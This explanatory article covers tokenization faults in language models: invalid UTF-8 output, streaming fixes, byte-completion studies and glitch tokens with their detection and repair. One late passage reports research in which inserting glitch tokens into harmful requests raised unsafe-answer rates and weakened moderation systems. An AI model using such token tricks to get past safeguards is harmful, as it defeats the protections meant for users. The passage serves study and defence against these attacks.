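These rates come from strings chosen to cause failures, so ordinary text should produce far fewer. GPT-4 can read and write Hindi even though its tokenizer splits many of the letters. Simple look-alike substitutions also tend to avoid the problem, because an unaccented Latin letter is a single byte, which no tokenizer can divide, and common Cyrillic letters usually have their own tokens. Firestone and colleagues tokenized a Serbian phrase with Qwen3's vocabulary and found that none of its Cyrillic letters were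 split across tokens.

The test also measured only whether models could repeat a string. Jang and colleagues sometimes saw a model confidently explain a term that probably doesn't exist, but they could not score such answers systematically, partly because the strings came from many languages they did not know.

### Why models can output invalid text

A model can output incomplete tokens in an order that doesn't form a character. For example, it may produce the first two bytes of ミ and then start a new character. The result is not valid UTF-8, and a program that expects valid text may stop with an error.

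Firestone and colleagues prove that a model can output invalid UTF-8 if its vocabulary has at least one token that is not valid UTF-8 by itself. Their proof is that a model can output any sequence of tokens from its vocabulary, including one made up of only the invalid token. Training can make such output rare, but it does not remove the token. The result also covers byte-fallback models, because about half of their single-byte tokens are invalid alone.

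A vocabulary made only of whole characters would avoid the problem, but it would have to be much larger than a byte vocabulary, which can cover every possible input with 256 entries. According to an earlier version of the paper *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* (2025), a whole-character vocabulary would need more than a million.

Valid output can also display incorrectly. Most chat programs convert tokens to text as they arrive, so that they can show an answer while the model is still writing it. Software usually shows invalid bytes as the replacement character, �. If a character is split across two tokens and the program converts each token separately, the reader sees two replacement characters instead of the letter.

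Firestone and colleagues describe this mathematically. Let *d* be the function that converts bytes to text, and let *x* and *y* be byte sequences. Converting tokens separately is safe only if *d*(*xy*) = *d*(*x*)*d*(*y*), a property that makes *d* a homomorphism. For *x* = E3 83 and *y* = 9F, *d*(*xy*) is ミ but *d*(*x*)*d*(*y*) is ��, so *d* is not a homomorphism.

Several widely used programs had this fault. In 2023, a user of Text Generation Inference, Hugging Face's program for running models on servers, reported missing and garbled characters in streamed text. A fix then spread from there to three similar programs, vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang.

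The remedy is to keep the original tokens and wait for complete characters. After each new token, the program converts the most recent tokens again, together with the new one. If the text has become longer and does not end in a replacement character, the program displays the added part. Otherwise it waits for the next token.

With the Sanskrit phrase above, the program shows nothing after the first token and अ after the second. The fifth token contains a complete combining sign and two bytes of the next consonant. The program displays neither until the sixth token supplies the consonant's last byte.

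This works only as long as the program still has the tokens. If one program converts the first five tokens of the phrase to text and another converts the remaining seven, joining the two texts does not restore the original, because the combining sign and the consonant at the join are lost. Deleting the invalid bytes doesn't help either. The Unicode Standard strongly discourages programs from deleting them silently, because the text on either side of the gap joins up and may take on a new meaning. Firestone and colleagues consider this warning especially relevant to programs that run code written by a model.

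Similar faults affect constrained generation, in which a program limits a model to tokens that fit a set of rules, such as the grammar of a programming language. Synchromesh and SynCode, two tools for this, checked the output character by character. A tokenizer may split the bytes of the mathematical symbol ∀ into two tokens, E2 88 and 80. Neither token is a complete character, so a tool that checks characters can't recognize them as the beginning and end of an allowed symbol.

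Firestone and colleagues solved this in SynCode by applying the rules to bytes. They tested the old and new versions by having a model choose one of three emoji for each of 100 tweets. The old version crashed every time, while the new version never crashed and the model chose the correct emoji for 62% of the tweets. Its other answers were valid emoji but the wrong choice.

### Learning to complete a character

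If a vocabulary permits invalid output, a model has to learn from its training text which bytes may follow which. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) measured how long this takes. They trained a small model (355 million parameters) on 80 billion tokens of Japanese, Korean, Chinese and English, and tested it at 420 points during training. Its byte-fallback vocabulary had only 8,000 entries, so it had to spell many characters in bytes. In the Chinese text, 56% of tokens were single bytes.

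In one test, Moon and colleagues gave the model only the first bytes of a character and had it continue. They scored the output by the share of its bytes that belonged to complete characters, plus partial credit for an unfinished character at the end. This score levelled off after 4.2 billion training tokens, while perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, levelled off after 2.1 billion.

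When a sentence came before the character, validity instead levelled off before perplexity. The delay therefore applies to a rare situation, since a model almost always has some text before the character it is writing.

At the end of training, the model scored 96.2% on common characters without context, but only 50.5% on a strict measure that requires the entire output to be valid. The strict measure also fails outputs that stop partway through a character, even if every byte so far is correct, so the lower score does not mean that half of the outputs contained an illegal byte.

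The number of bytes in a character affected the model's score more than the character's rarity did. In a control experiment, the model scored between 87.8% and 89.4% on three-byte characters at every frequency level, including unseen characters. It scored 84.0% on unseen four-byte characters. When it received only the first byte of a four-byte character, it produced the two hearts emoji (U+1F495), the only four-byte character in its training text, in all 43 cases.

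Valid UTF-8 can still encode the wrong character. Given a sentence and the first bytes of the next character, the model completed the character correctly in at most 60.3% of cases. Moon and colleagues examined 51 failures in which the model gave the correct ending a higher probability than the one it produced. It missed the correct ending because it chose the most probable byte at each step. Each wrong byte was valid in that position and depended only on the character's first byte. After E3, for example, the model always chose 80. In these cases it had learned which second byte was most common but did not adjust its choice to the sentence.

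A program can prevent invalid output by blocking every token that would break the rules of UTF-8. This would not have corrected any of the 51 failures, because the model's output already followed those rules. Moon and colleagues suggest that searching several possible continuations might recover the right character, but they have not tried it.

They also gave both tests to ten openly available models. The table shows the largest model of each series next to their own, with strict validity in the second column. The scores are averages over prompts with different numbers of bytes, so they can't be compared directly with those above.

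| Model | Valid output | Right character from context |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and colleagues' model, 0.4B | 39.8% | 47.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.9% | 33.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.9% | 23.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 89.8% | 0.5% |

Qwen3.5 produced valid text far more often than the others but almost never the right character. Moon and colleagues attribute the differences in the last column to the tokenizers. With a small byte-fallback vocabulary, many characters have to be spelled in bytes during training, so the model is trained more on spelling them that way. Moon and colleagues classify Gemma 3 as byte-level, whereas Firestone and colleagues list it as byte-fallback. If Firestone and colleagues are right, the type of tokenizer does not explain Gemma's score of zero, and its vocabulary size is a better explanation.

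The scores near zero are probably weak evidence about how models handle ordinary writing. The test used characters missing from a vocabulary of 8,000 entries, but many of these have their own tokens in a vocabulary as large as Qwen3.5's. A model with that vocabulary normally writes such a character as a single token. The test instead began the character with separate bytes, which the model would hardly ever have seen for that character in training.

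### Strange characters with other causes

Replacement characters in an answer suggest a problem with the bytes, but valid characters that are out of place usually have another cause, as in two well-known cases from 2025.

People asked chatbots for a seahorse emoji, which Unicode does not have. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, ChatGPT gave a long, confused answer with other emoji and repeatedly contradicted itself about whether the seahorse emoji existed. Gemini and Meta AI correctly replied that it did not.

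Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, published on vgel.me, examines the behavior with the logit lens, which applies a model's output step to its intermediate layers to see which tokens score highest there. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that, to write an emoji, the model has to build an internal vector close to that of the emoji's output token or tokens. For the seahorse, it combines the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji". The output step then compares this vector with those of the available tokens. None represents a seahorse emoji, so it selects something else.

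The model must also have treated the seahorse emoji as real. In a passage quoted by duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests that the model may have learned this from the many people who believe the emoji exists, or inferred it from the other sea animals in Unicode. A proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018. *Long time no sea* (2026), an article on the history of emoji, reports that an early set included a seahorse before the well-known Japanese sets of the 1990s.

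*The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) calls the failure to produce a seahorse emoji a vocabulary gap and distinguishes it from ordinary hallucination. That describes the last step well, when the model tries to output the emoji, but treating the emoji as real is an ordinary factual error. The gap is also in Unicode, which has no code point for a seahorse emoji. A byte-level model can spell any code point, so a missing token alone would not stop it.

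In the second case, in August and September 2025, some users who wrote to Anthropic's Claude models in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to a faulty configuration that the company installed on August 25 on its servers with Google's TPU chips. An optimization there occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the given context. A user might find the Thai greeting สวัสดี in the middle of an English answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.

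The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. The same models worked normally for customers who used them through other companies' platforms, which suggests the fault was in Anthropic's servers rather than the tokenizer or the training.

Around the same time, a separate fault in the compiler for these chips sometimes removed the most probable token from the choices. Anthropic confirmed this for Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The fault was hard to find because whether it appeared depended on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic's usual tests had missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers well after a single wrong token. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters to the tests it runs before installing new software.

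## Glitch tokens, the vocabulary entries a model barely learned

A token made of whole, valid characters can still cause errors if it rarely appeared in the model's training data. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a sample of text, then train the model on a different, much larger collection. A string that is common in the sample gets its own token, but if the larger collection rarely contains that string, the model has little chance to learn what the token means or which letters it stands for.

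An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that a model barely learned. A glitch token is one that makes a model fail at a simple task, such as repeating it. The two groups overlap, but models also fail on some tokens that appeared often in training, so the number of glitch tokens depends on the tasks. Published counts for two closely related Llama models, with vocabularies of the same size, are 556 and 22,026.

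### The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp

In 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not handle certain strings. The best known is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which GPT-2's tokenizer encodes, with its leading space, as a single token. Rumbelow had noticed that these tokens' embeddings were unusually close to the average of all embeddings.

A follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, compares how often three models could repeat 85 anomalous strings, 100 English words and 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits:

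| Model | Anomalous strings | English words | Nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 | 89 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| GPT-J | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |

Most of the nonsense strings were presumably absent from GPT-J's training data, but the model repeated all of them. The tokenizer splits such a string into short, common tokens, which the model can copy one by one. The model can probably copy most words that contain a stray accent or a Cyrillic letter in the same way, because the unusual character breaks the word into short, common tokens.

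*Glitch Token Catalog* uses OpenWebText, a recreation of GPT-2's training data, to trace the GPT-2 tokens that were still unexplained. It finds sources for all but two, which are made up of question marks and hyphens. GPT-4 had similar tokens. *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* (Willison, 2023) describes GPT-4 reading the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". The token may come from the Reddit user davidjl123, who wrote 163,477 posts in a forum where people count upwards together.

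Li and colleagues sorted the failures into several types in a 2024 study, which The Daily Omnivore's *Glitch Token* (2025) summarizes. Some failures change the token only slightly, as when a Llama 2 model repeated the German word "wurden" ("became") as "werden" ("become"). In others, the output has nothing to do with the token. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered "Distribute" when asked to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", and a Mistral model turned two brackets and a caret into four carets.

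In another case from the study, text-davinci-003 described the request instead of repeating "Assuming". The model must have seen this word very often, so a lack of training is an unlikely cause. Repetition tests evidently pick up other faults as well.

### Finding under-trained tokens in a model's weights

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) present a largely automatic way to find under-trained tokens in any model whose weights are public. They examine the tokenizer, rank its tokens by their embeddings, and then test the most suspicious ones on the model.

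To examine the tokenizer, they convert each token to text and tokenize that text again. If the same token doesn't come back, they class it as unreachable, meaning no text produces it. They leave unreachable and incomplete tokens out of the later steps because they can't reliably put them into a test prompt.

The ranking uses the fact that a model needs two vectors for each token. The input embedding represents the token when the model reads it, and the output embedding determines its probability of being the next token. Models with tied embeddings use the same vector for both.

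If the two are separate, the model's predictions affect an input embedding only when the token occurs in the training text. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. The input embedding of a token that never occurs therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its starting value, which is usually small. Land and Bartolo rank these tokens by the length of the embedding *e*:

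‖*e*‖ = √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + … + *e*ₙ²)

The shorter the embedding, the more suspicious the token.

Tied embeddings need a different measure because every training step changes every output embedding. At each step, training lowers the probability of all tokens other than the correct one. A token that is never correct only ever gets pushed down, so the embeddings of all such tokens move in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo take a set *T* of tokens that almost certainly went unused, such as placeholders that the developers reserved for later, and average their output embeddings:

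*u* = (1/|*T*|) Σ *e*ᵢ, for all tokens *i* in *T*

They then calculate the cosine distance between this average and the embedding of each token:

*C*ᵢ = 1 − (*e*ᵢ · *u*) / (‖*e*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*‖)

The distance is 0 when an embedding points in the same direction as *u* and 1 when the two are at right angles, so a small value suggests an under-trained token. Land and Bartolo also tried correcting for a direction that all embeddings share, but this gave no consistent improvement.

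In the last step, Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with three prompts that make the token the obvious continuation. One contains a long series of identical inputs and outputs and stops before the last output. Another gives an example in which the answer starts by repeating the phrase being asked about, then asks what the token means. The third repeats the token many times. The model generates three tokens after each prompt, and they count the candidate as a confirmed glitch token if its probability stays below 1% at every position.

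Land and Bartolo checked the method on OLMo v1.7, an open model for which they could count how often each token occurs in the training data. The method's rankings followed these counts closely, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When they ran the repetition test on all 49,575 eligible tokens, 191 failed, and 92% of those were in the top 2% of the ranking.

The length of a token's input embedding depends on how developers apply weight decay. The first version of OLMo was trained without weight decay on its embeddings, so Land and Bartolo had to rank its tokens by their output embeddings. In GPT-NeoX, weight decay affects only the embeddings in use at each step, so the embeddings of unused tokens don't shrink to zero, though they are still shorter than most.

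### How many tokens fail the test

Land and Bartolo usually confirmed between 5% and 50% of the tokens they tested, or about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. The table shows some of their results:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
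| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

GPT-NeoX and OLMo provide good evidence that a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model causes the problem. GPT-NeoX's developers built its tokenizer from the model's training data, and only 10 tokens failed the test. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on other text, and 178 failed. GPT-J likewise reuses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many confirmed glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL. One of those confirmed in GPT-J is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which passed the test in GPT-2.

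The two Gemma models share a tokenizer, yet the smaller one failed on almost four times as many tokens, so the count also depends on the model. For Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, and many more would probably fail among the 98% of the vocabulary that Land and Bartolo did not test.

### Unused bytes, fragments and leftovers

Many tokenizers have a token for each of the 256 bytes, but UTF-8 never uses the bytes F5 to FF, so those tokens stay untrained. Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral also have byte tokens for the plain English letters. The tokenizer never produces these, because each letter also has a regular token. StarCoder2, a family of code models, has no token for the byte F1, which begins no character that Unicode currently assigns. Text that contains this byte produces the end-of-document token.

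Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, because it builds long tokens from shorter ones and keeps the shorter ones. GPT-2's token " TheNitrome" was an intermediate step in building the user name " TheNitromeFan". Once the longer token exists, the shorter one hardly ever occurs by itself. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* calls these fragments "BPE subtoken artifacts". A byte-level tokenizer can also produce fragments that split a character, which explains many of the under-trained incomplete tokens.

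A single document can create a token. The developers of StarCoder2 published the text from which they built its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could look up where odd tokens came from. Several long ones came from one document that repeated Latin filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be. Another file, a list of Wordle answers sorted by dialect, produced "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for the Swiss German of eastern Switzerland. Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document can contribute to the count for a merge.

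Errors in preparing the text also put odd tokens in the vocabulary. The Chinese model Yi has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program mishandled the code for a line break, `\n`, and left the n attached to the next word. GPT-4's splitting pattern, which allows one other character, such as a dollar sign, before a word, made some rare tokens even rarer. For example, its token "$PostalCodesNL" matches only when the dollar sign comes directly before the name.

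### Rare scripts, old letters and marks

Several of the under-trained tokens in Land and Bartolo's examples come from rare scripts or unusual combinations of characters:

| Model | Token | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | a letter of the Limbu script | script of a language of Nepal and northeastern India |
| Mistral 7B | U+EFC0 | a code point that Unicode leaves free for private use |
| Gemma | müſſen | German "must", with the old long s |
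| Gemma | हिंदीखरीदारी | the Hindi words for "Hindi" and "shopping" without a space |
| Qwen1.5 | 읤 | a possible Korean syllable that normal text never uses |
| Llama 3 | ЎыџNЎыџN | Cyrillic letters mixed with a Latin N |
| Rakuten 7B | 稲田大学 | "Waseda University" without its first character |

The Llama 3 token is a mixed-script string. No standard alphabet has both the Belarusian Ў and the Serbian џ, so the token probably comes from text decoded with the wrong encoding. NFKC normalization replaces each long s in müſſen with an ordinary s, so a tokenizer that applied it would never use the token müſſen.

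None of these examples contains a stray accent. The Hindi token includes combining marks, but they are the ordinary vowel signs of its words. This fits how BPE works, because a letter with an accidental accent would get a token only if it occurred very often in the tokenizer's sample.

Cohere's developers added more than 1,400 emoji tokens to Command R's vocabulary by hand, but the tokenizer never produces them, and their embeddings look untrained. The vocabulary also contains incomplete tokens for the English flag followed by invisible characters. Land and Bartolo traced these tokens to an open-source program that turned flag images on Wikipedia pages into emoji.

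### How the definition changes the count

Other methods look for glitch tokens in the model's behavior. GlitchMiner, a tool from 2024, measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, using the entropy of its prediction:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero if the model gives one token all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. GlitchMiner starts from some tokens and calculates which changes to their embeddings would raise the entropy most. It then tries nearby tokens in that direction. This avoids assuming what a glitch token's embedding looks like, which differs between models. However, a search for high entropy is likely to miss tokens on which the model is confident but wrong.

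GlitchQuiz, which Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, tests tokens directly with three tasks. The model has to repeat the token, spell it character by character, and count its characters. In a second paper, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, applied these tasks to the whole vocabulary of ten models and classed every token that failed at least one task as a glitch token. They also report how many tokens fail under narrower definitions:

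| Definition of a glitch token | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Fails repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Fails repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.17%) | 29,451 (11.86%) |

Even the first row is far above the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B. They tested only 2% of the vocabulary and counted a token only if the model gave it almost no probability even after many examples. GlitchQuiz uses one prompt per task and takes the model's most probable answer. In the repetition task, the answer must match the token byte for byte, so a missing space may be enough to fail. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens.

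Spelling and counting are also difficult because the model receives a token as one unit and has to learn separately which characters it contains. It can understand and use a word correctly without being able to count its letters. Tang and colleagues argue that the length failures are specific to particular tokens, because at least 80% of each vocabulary passes that task. But some tokens are longer than others or in less common languages, so the pass rate does not rule out a general weakness in counting.

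By the broadest definition, Llama-3.1-70B has 15,878 glitch tokens, about 6,000 fewer than the 8B model, even though the two have the same vocabulary. Across the ten models, the share of the vocabulary made up of glitch tokens ranges from 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% for Mistral-7B, which has the smallest vocabulary.

Tang and colleagues also test safety in both papers. In the first, they find that glitch tokens make it easier to obtain unsafe answers, that tokens from one model can affect others, and that moderation systems are vulnerable too. The average unsafe rate was 96.36% before repair. In the second, they put randomly chosen glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. They do not report the rate for the same requests without the tokens, so this figure alone does not show how much the tokens contributed.

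### Reports about current models

*GlitchPatch* cites cases in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as evidence that the problem persists in current models, but only the GPT-5 case clearly involves glitch tokens.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, asked GPT-5 to repeat ауааԥсыра, the word for "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 answered with a word in the Malayalam script of southern India that apparently means "people". The meanings are close, so the model had probably learned something about the token's meaning but could not reproduce the token.

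GPT-5's weights are not public, so Finke looked for suspicious tokens in gpt-oss, a pair of open models from OpenAI. Their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's and has 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's documentation, *gpt-oss*. Finke found 936 with very short embeddings, mainly reserved tokens and unused bytes, as Land and Bartolo's method would predict. One was a five-byte sequence that Finke tentatively explains as a Chinese character in GBK, an older encoding, followed by another in UTF-8.

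Many of the tokens that GPT-5 failed on had unusually long embeddings, so a ranking by shortest embedding would have placed them last. They included words in Abkhaz, Armenian, Gujarati and Thai, and Chinese advertising phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke asked GPT-5 and related models to translate 50 of the Chinese phrases, four times each. The models recognized some phrases and not others, so training had evidently covered part of the list. Claude 4, the control, always answered correctly. One commenter warned that many factors influence an embedding's length, so it should not count as proof by itself.

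*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports the Claude case. When a short prompt of ordinary words announced more text and then broke off, Opus 5 wrote what looked like another user's message or a whole conversation. *What Claude Saw Below* describes the same effect. Hruss thinks the model was completing a prompt that seemed unfinished, though some users suspected they were seeing other people's prompts. One commenter on Hruss's post saw the effect in about 70% of attempts, while another tried more than 30 times in Claude's own app without success. An under-trained token is an unlikely explanation, because the words are common and the effect depends on how the prompt ends.

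For GPT-6, *GlitchPatch* cites a bug report from OpenAI's forum about an "infinite token repetition loop". The report is weak evidence of a glitch token because its title doesn't mention a particular token and models can get into loops for many reasons.

OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their tokenizers, which can make old glitch tokens harmless. Land and Bartolo found that several strings from Claude 2's vocabulary caused errors in Claude 2.1 but not in Claude 3. GPT-4o's tokenizer, which replaced GPT-4's, has its own under-trained tokens, including the Chinese character 頃, which appeared to make the model end its answer.

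### Deleting merge rules

The obvious repair is to delete the merge rule that creates the bad token. The tokenizer then produces two smaller tokens instead, and models can often read text in that form.

Tang and colleagues tried this on every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B. It repaired 36.82% of them in Llama and 40.73% in Qwen, but both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. In Llama, the change fixed about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300 normal ones, which raised the share of glitch tokens from 17.17% to 18.91%. In Qwen, the share rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

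The damage occurs because longer tokens depend on the same rules. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer needs it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", "Infrastructure" splits into three tokens and the model fails the test on it.

Deleting one more level of rules, which splits tokens into smaller pieces, raised the share of repaired tokens to 44.23% in Qwen but lowered it to 33.14% in Llama. In both models, the damage to normal tokens grew with each level.

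### Changing the model

Earlier repairs change the model but not the tokenizer. GlitchProber monitors neurons in the later layers while the model runs and corrects unusual values. GlitchEdit, from the first paper by Tang and colleagues, replaces a glitch token's embedding with a mixture of its old value and the embeddings of up to ten nearby normal tokens. GlitchCleaner trains a small add-on, called an adapter, that activates when a glitch token appears.

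In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, GlitchEdit reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 96.36% to 2.87%. All these methods require access to the model's internals, and *GlitchPatch* argues that companies avoid such changes because they must then retest the whole system.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch, from October 2026, runs a program after the tokenizer that looks up each token in a table and replaces known glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text. It leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged. The tokenizer can still use "rastructure" to build "infrastructure", because the program replaces "rastructure" only if it remains as a token at the end.

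Most of the work goes into preparing the table. For each glitch token, the program finds the ways to divide its bytes into tokens that passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks. These divisions don't have to follow the tokenizer's merges. There can be too many to test fully, so the program ranks them by a quick estimate of how likely they are to fail:

*J* = Σ *f*(*v*) + 0.5 Σ *f*(*u*, *v*) + 0.02 *Δ*

Here *f*(*v*) is the failure rate of each token *v* on three extra prompts, *f*(*u*, *v*) is the rate for each pair of neighbours, and *Δ* is the number of tokens that the replacement adds. The eight divisions with the lowest scores go on to the next stage, where each must first pass one test for repetition, one for spelling and one for length. The program then calculates its utility from twelve other prompts:

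*U* = *F*/*m* − *κR*/*m*₊ − *λΔ*/*B*

*F* is the number of prompts that failed with the original token but succeed with the replacement, and *m* is the total number of prompts, 12. *R* is the number that succeeded before but fail with the replacement, and *m*₊ is the number that succeeded before. The penalty *κ* for new failures is 2. The last term slightly favours short replacements, with *λ* = 0.02 and a limit *B* of 8 added tokens.

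Suppose a glitch token passes 4 of the 12 prompts, and a candidate replacement uses three tokens, two more than the original. If the replacement fixes six of the eight failures and breaks nothing, its utility is 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.495. If it also breaks one of the four prompts that worked before, a penalty of 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 lowers its utility to −0.005. The program accepts only replacements with a utility above 0.05, so it would reject this one.

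The best division must then pass four new prompts. If it fails any of them, the program keeps the original token and does not try the second-best division, because repeated attempts would increase the chance of passing by luck.

### Results and gaps in the tests

Tang and colleagues compared GlitchPatch with the three earlier methods on ten models with six families of tokenizers:

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken, all ten models |
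|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | values in the later layers | 24.63% | 382 |
| GlitchEdit | embeddings | 58.39% | 182 |
| GlitchCleaner | adds an adapter | 70.73% | 713 |
| GlitchPatch | the tokens the model receives | 85.10% | 0 |

GlitchPatch reduced the average share of glitch tokens from 14.88% to 2.27%. It fixed the most on Llama-3.1-70B (91.04%) and the fewest on the small Gemma-4-E4B (80.50%). The zero in the last column is by design, because the model's input changes only when the text contains a token from GlitchPatch's table. Preparing that table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 chips, and using it slowed answers by less than 0.1% on average.

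The choice of replacement affects how many glitch tokens are fixed. When Tang and colleagues split every glitch token by a fixed rule, the best rule fixed no more than 54%. Limiting the search to the tokenizer's own merges lowered the result for Qwen3.8-27B from 87.50% to 73.82%. About 5% of that model's glitch tokens had no possible replacement, mostly because they were single bytes or other very short units.

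The prompts used to choose replacements are worded differently from those in the final test, but both cover the same three kinds of task. In a separate test, five models had to answer questions about names, copy sentences exactly and complete code, with glitch tokens in every task. Repair raised average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8%, so the benefit extends beyond the original tasks. Without repair, the models failed at least one of the new tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. The rest caused no errors, although they count as glitch tokens under the broad definition.

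Glitch tokens rarely affect results on standard benchmarks. Only 1.9% of the questions in four common benchmarks contained one. GlitchPatch replaced a token in 489 cases, which improved the result in five and worsened it in two.

The results combine all languages and scripts, so they don't show whether GlitchPatch works as well for Abkhaz or Hindi tokens as for fragments of English code. Tang and colleagues tested only open models, with reasoning turned off for Qwen. Each task in the final test has only one prompt, so some of the repaired tokens may have been borderline cases that almost any change to the input would have fixed.

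GlitchPatch also changes only what the model reads, so it does not help when the model has trouble writing a glitch token in its answer. The table fits only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after any further training.

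## How much accuracy falls when characters are altered

Glitch tokens are rare in ordinary questions, but decorative fonts, pasted Cyrillic letters and stray accents can appear in them, and each may change many words at once. How much accuracy a model loses depends on both its tokenizer and its training, and comparing commercial models cannot separate the two because they differ in both. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore tested their fourteen small models, which differ only in their tokenizers, on the same altered questions. These models lost about a tenth of their correct answers when the text contained look-alike letters, and more than half when accents were added to English text. Some larger and newer models lose much less, depending on the kind of text and the task.

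### The fourteen models and their test

Each model has about a billion parameters, not counting its embeddings, and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. All the models trained on about 100 billion tokens, with 40 billion in English and 15 billion each in Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Persian. They also started from the same random values, including the embedding of any token that two models' tokenizers share.

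The core of the test is 40 simple questions written as unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", each with four possible answers. Native speakers translated them into the other four languages and wrote altered versions based on what people really type or paste. With some extra questions on arithmetic and science, the test has 4,941 items. Altıntaş and colleagues chose questions that most of the models answered correctly in their normal form, so that a wrong answer to an altered version would usually be caused by the alteration.

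The models do not write anything. For each possible answer *a* to a question *q*, a program calculates

score(*a*) = log *P*(*a* | *q*) / (number of bytes in *a*)

and takes the answer with the highest score as the model's choice. *P*(*a* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives the answer as a continuation of the question. Dividing by the number of bytes stops long answers from losing just because they are long. Most items alter only the question and leave the answers in normal text.

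The main measure is the relative accuracy drop:

drop = (accuracy on normal text − accuracy on altered text) / accuracy on normal text

For example, the model with GPT-4o's tokenizer answered 93% of the normal English questions correctly. Its drop on homoglyphs was 0.14, or an accuracy of about 80%, because (0.93 − 0.80) / 0.93 = 0.14. A negative drop means a model did better on the altered text.

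Guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, so a model that starts at 95% accuracy and ends up guessing has a relative drop of 0.74 rather than 1. A drop of 0.60 would leave the same model with only 38% of its answers correct.

### Look-alike letters and added accents

The table shows the average drop for seven kinds of change. The last column is a rough estimate based on the models' average accuracy on normal questions in the same language.

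| Change | Language | Average drop | Range across tokenizers | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Chinese | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.13 | 93% |
| Wrong accents | Italian | 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.30 | 73% |
| Homoglyphs | English | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.28 | 85% |
| Invisible characters | Persian | 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.38 | 59% |
| Optional vowel marks | Persian | 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.60 | 46% |
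| Styled letters | English | 0.59 | 0.09 to 0.67 | 39% |
| Added accents | English | 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.69 | 38% |

Homoglyphs lowered accuracy about as much as ordinary changes did. Rewording an English question without changing its meaning lowered accuracy by an average of 0.08, and spelling mistakes lowered it by an average of 0.14. Since the models had already answered these questions correctly in one wording, almost any change was likely to make them get a few wrong.

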